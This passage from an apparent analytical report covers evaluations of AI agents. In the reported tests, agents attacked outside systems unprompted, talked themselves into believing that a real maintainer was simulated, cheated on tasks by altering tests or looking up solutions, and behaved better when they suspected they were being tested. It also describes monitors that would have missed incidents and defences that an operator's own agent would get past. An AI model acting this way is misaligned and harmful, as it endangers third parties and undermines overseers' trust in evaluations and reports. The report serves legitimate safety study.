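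They then put eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rate was 60 per cent for Mythos 5, 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 8 per cent for Opus 4.8, 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never tried. All eight faced the same kind of set-up, so the set-up alone can't explain the differences.

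Anthropic has since changed its view and now attributes its incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task, and partly to recklessness. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same bias. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one supported the conclusion that he was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 often found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too.

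The objection is still partly right, because the rates depend heavily on the set-up. In Anthropic's own replica of its Mythos 5 incident, where the only solution lay outside the stated limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time, far more often than in AISI's exercises. The two tests measure somewhat different things, but an agent is probably much more likely to break the rules when it can't complete the task within them. These percentages don't estimate how often a customer's agent would attack somebody.

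However, customers create some of the same conditions by setting tasks that turn out to be impossible, connecting agents to the internet and forgetting to list what is forbidden. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use because most customers don't ask for a cyberattack. That is plausible, but Anthropic also admits that it saw no warning of misbehaviour this severe in its tests before release.

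### A reliability failure that breaches somebody else's security

Nobody was trying to make these models fail, so under the definitions used here this was a reliability failure. The classification is similar under Rescorla's rule, because the input wasn't malicious. But the maintainer faced a deliberate attack by an agent that changed its approach as he responded, and AISI declared a security incident. Both descriptions are correct, because the agent was unreliable and it attacked the security of somebody else's software.

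This weakens one practical use of the distinction, because an average failure rate is no longer a good guide to the harm. An agent that turns on outsiders looks for weak points in their systems. The expected number of break-ins is

N × q × s

where N is the number of runs, q is the chance that a run turns on an outsider, and s is the chance that such a run gets in. For an ordinary mistake, such as a request sent to the wrong web address, s is close to zero. For an agent that is searching for a way in, s rises with its hacking skill.

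If a provider's agents made a million runs a day and attacked an outside system in one run out of 100,000, there would be ten attacks a day. If one attack in 1,000 succeeded, there would be a break-in about every 100 days. A more skilled model that attacked just as often but succeeded one time in five would cause two break-ins a day.

Greater skill may also raise q. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack in AISI's exercises, the main cause, according to their written reasoning, was a practical obstacle. The other five models mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of bounds. GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a version of GPT-5.5 that was better at getting round obstacles might attack more often.

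The threat model changes a good deal when the attacker can be the operator's own agent. The agent is only trying to finish its task, but it starts with whatever passwords, tools and network access the operator has given it. It can also keep trying for many hours; the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

Several of the defences described earlier would do little against such an attacker. A filter that looks for planted instructions would have none to find, and banning the account would punish an honest customer. CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the plan, but it doesn't protect against that model deciding to deceive somebody on its own. Limits on what the agent can reach and checks on each action before it happens would still work. Anthropic found that such checks in Claude Code, its programming tool, would have blocked two of its three main incidents.

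The victims also have fewer options. A company worried about prompt injection can choose a more resistant model, but the maintainer hadn't chosen Mythos 5, couldn't control its settings, and had to rely on his own caution. The danger can also begin before a product exists, because developers and testers run new models without the safeguards that customers will get. A security assessment that covers only the released product would miss all the incidents above.

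### How often agents cheat

Agents break rules far more often than they attack outside systems. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, and a model can learn to earn rewards in ways the developer didn't intend, which NIST calls reward hacking. For example, an agent asked to make a program pass its tests might alter the tests.

AISI measured how often five models cheated on hacking tasks that had clear rules and a proper solution, running each model 475 times. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6, GPT-5.5 in 11.4, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8. If the runs were independent, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates, but it could explain the gaps between models ranked next to each other. AISI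 treats the figures as lower bounds, because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

The models cheated in ways that ranged from looking up solutions online to attacking systems outside the exercise. When AISI questioned them afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of cases. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. Cheating also makes the tests used to support security claims less reliable, because a model that looks up the answer seems more skilful than it is.

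A model's cheating rate doesn't show whether it will attack outside systems. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated about equally often, but in the simulated exercises Sol tried to deliver malicious code 7 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 never did. Cheating and attacks may still be connected. IT之家 cites Anthropic research published in August in which models that had learnt to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

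Gray Swan's tracker measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent. The rate was 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports much higher cheating rates on another test, CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Opus 5.5 again did best, but it cheated 11 per cent of the time, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came second with 39 per cent. Any OpenAI model in that ranking must therefore have cheated at least 39 per cent of the time, whereas OpenAI's best models score about 1 per cent on the tracker. The model versions may differ, but the tests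 evidently elicit cheating in different ways. CheatBench co-creator Mantas Mazeika says that a plain instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep the cheating under control.

### Whether resisting attackers goes with keeping to the rules

If careful training made models both resistant to jailbreaks and less likely to cheat, a customer could judge a model by either quality. Three models on the tracker fit this idea because they rank in the same order for jailbreaks and cheating, but this would happen by chance one time in six if the two were unrelated. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rates of the three for chemical jailbreaks, biological jailbreaks and cheating. Gray Swan ranks GPT-6.2 Sol second on all three measures, with a cheating rate of 1.1 per cent, and Gemini 4 Neon third, with 8.0 per cent.

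The rankings for resisting prompt injection only partly match those for cheating. Nvidia and Moonshot made the models that attackers hijacked most easily, and open-weight models from the same two companies ranked among the worst for cheating. But Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon resisted hijacking best, while OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places for not cheating.

The clearest counterexample comes from combining the study by Järviniemi and colleagues with The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), which gives earlier results from Gray Swan's prompt-injection test for four of the models in that study.

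| Model | Hijacked within 15 attacks (Gray Swan) | Tried to attack an outsider unprompted (AISI, simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 7% |

Attackers hijacked Mythos 5 about an eighth as often as they hijacked GPT-5.6 Sol, but Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders more than eight times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both results may reflect the same disposition. A model that sticks to its user's task will ignore instructions planted by outsiders, and may also ignore outsiders' interests. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which favours finishing the task contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour, though they call their evidence indirect. Opus 5 did well on both measures, so a model can resist hijacking without being prone to attack outsiders.

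Two tests of whether a model follows rules can give different results. Gray Swan (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra among five models with the lowest cheating rates, between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent, but in AISI's exercises the model tried to deliver malicious code 32 per cent of the time. A customer who wants to know whether an agent might harm outsiders needs a test of that specific behaviour.

### What has changed since July

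AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default, and its staff must justify access for each evaluation. It is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task has a proper solution. It has been auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, is to review the incident independently.

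Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases and found none as serious as the four it had disclosed. It has set conditions that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and its pre-release tests now include an exercise with no permitted solution. It reports that its new live monitors reliably detect the behaviour seen in the incidents, but one of its newer monitors that review runs after they finish would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

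Newer Anthropic models attack outside systems much less often in AISI's exercises, perhaps partly because they recognise that their conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. This rise is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results of its tool calls were fabricated, which was true in these exercises. It might behave better on a real network. But when Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer, who was a real person, it also wrote that its targets were simulated.
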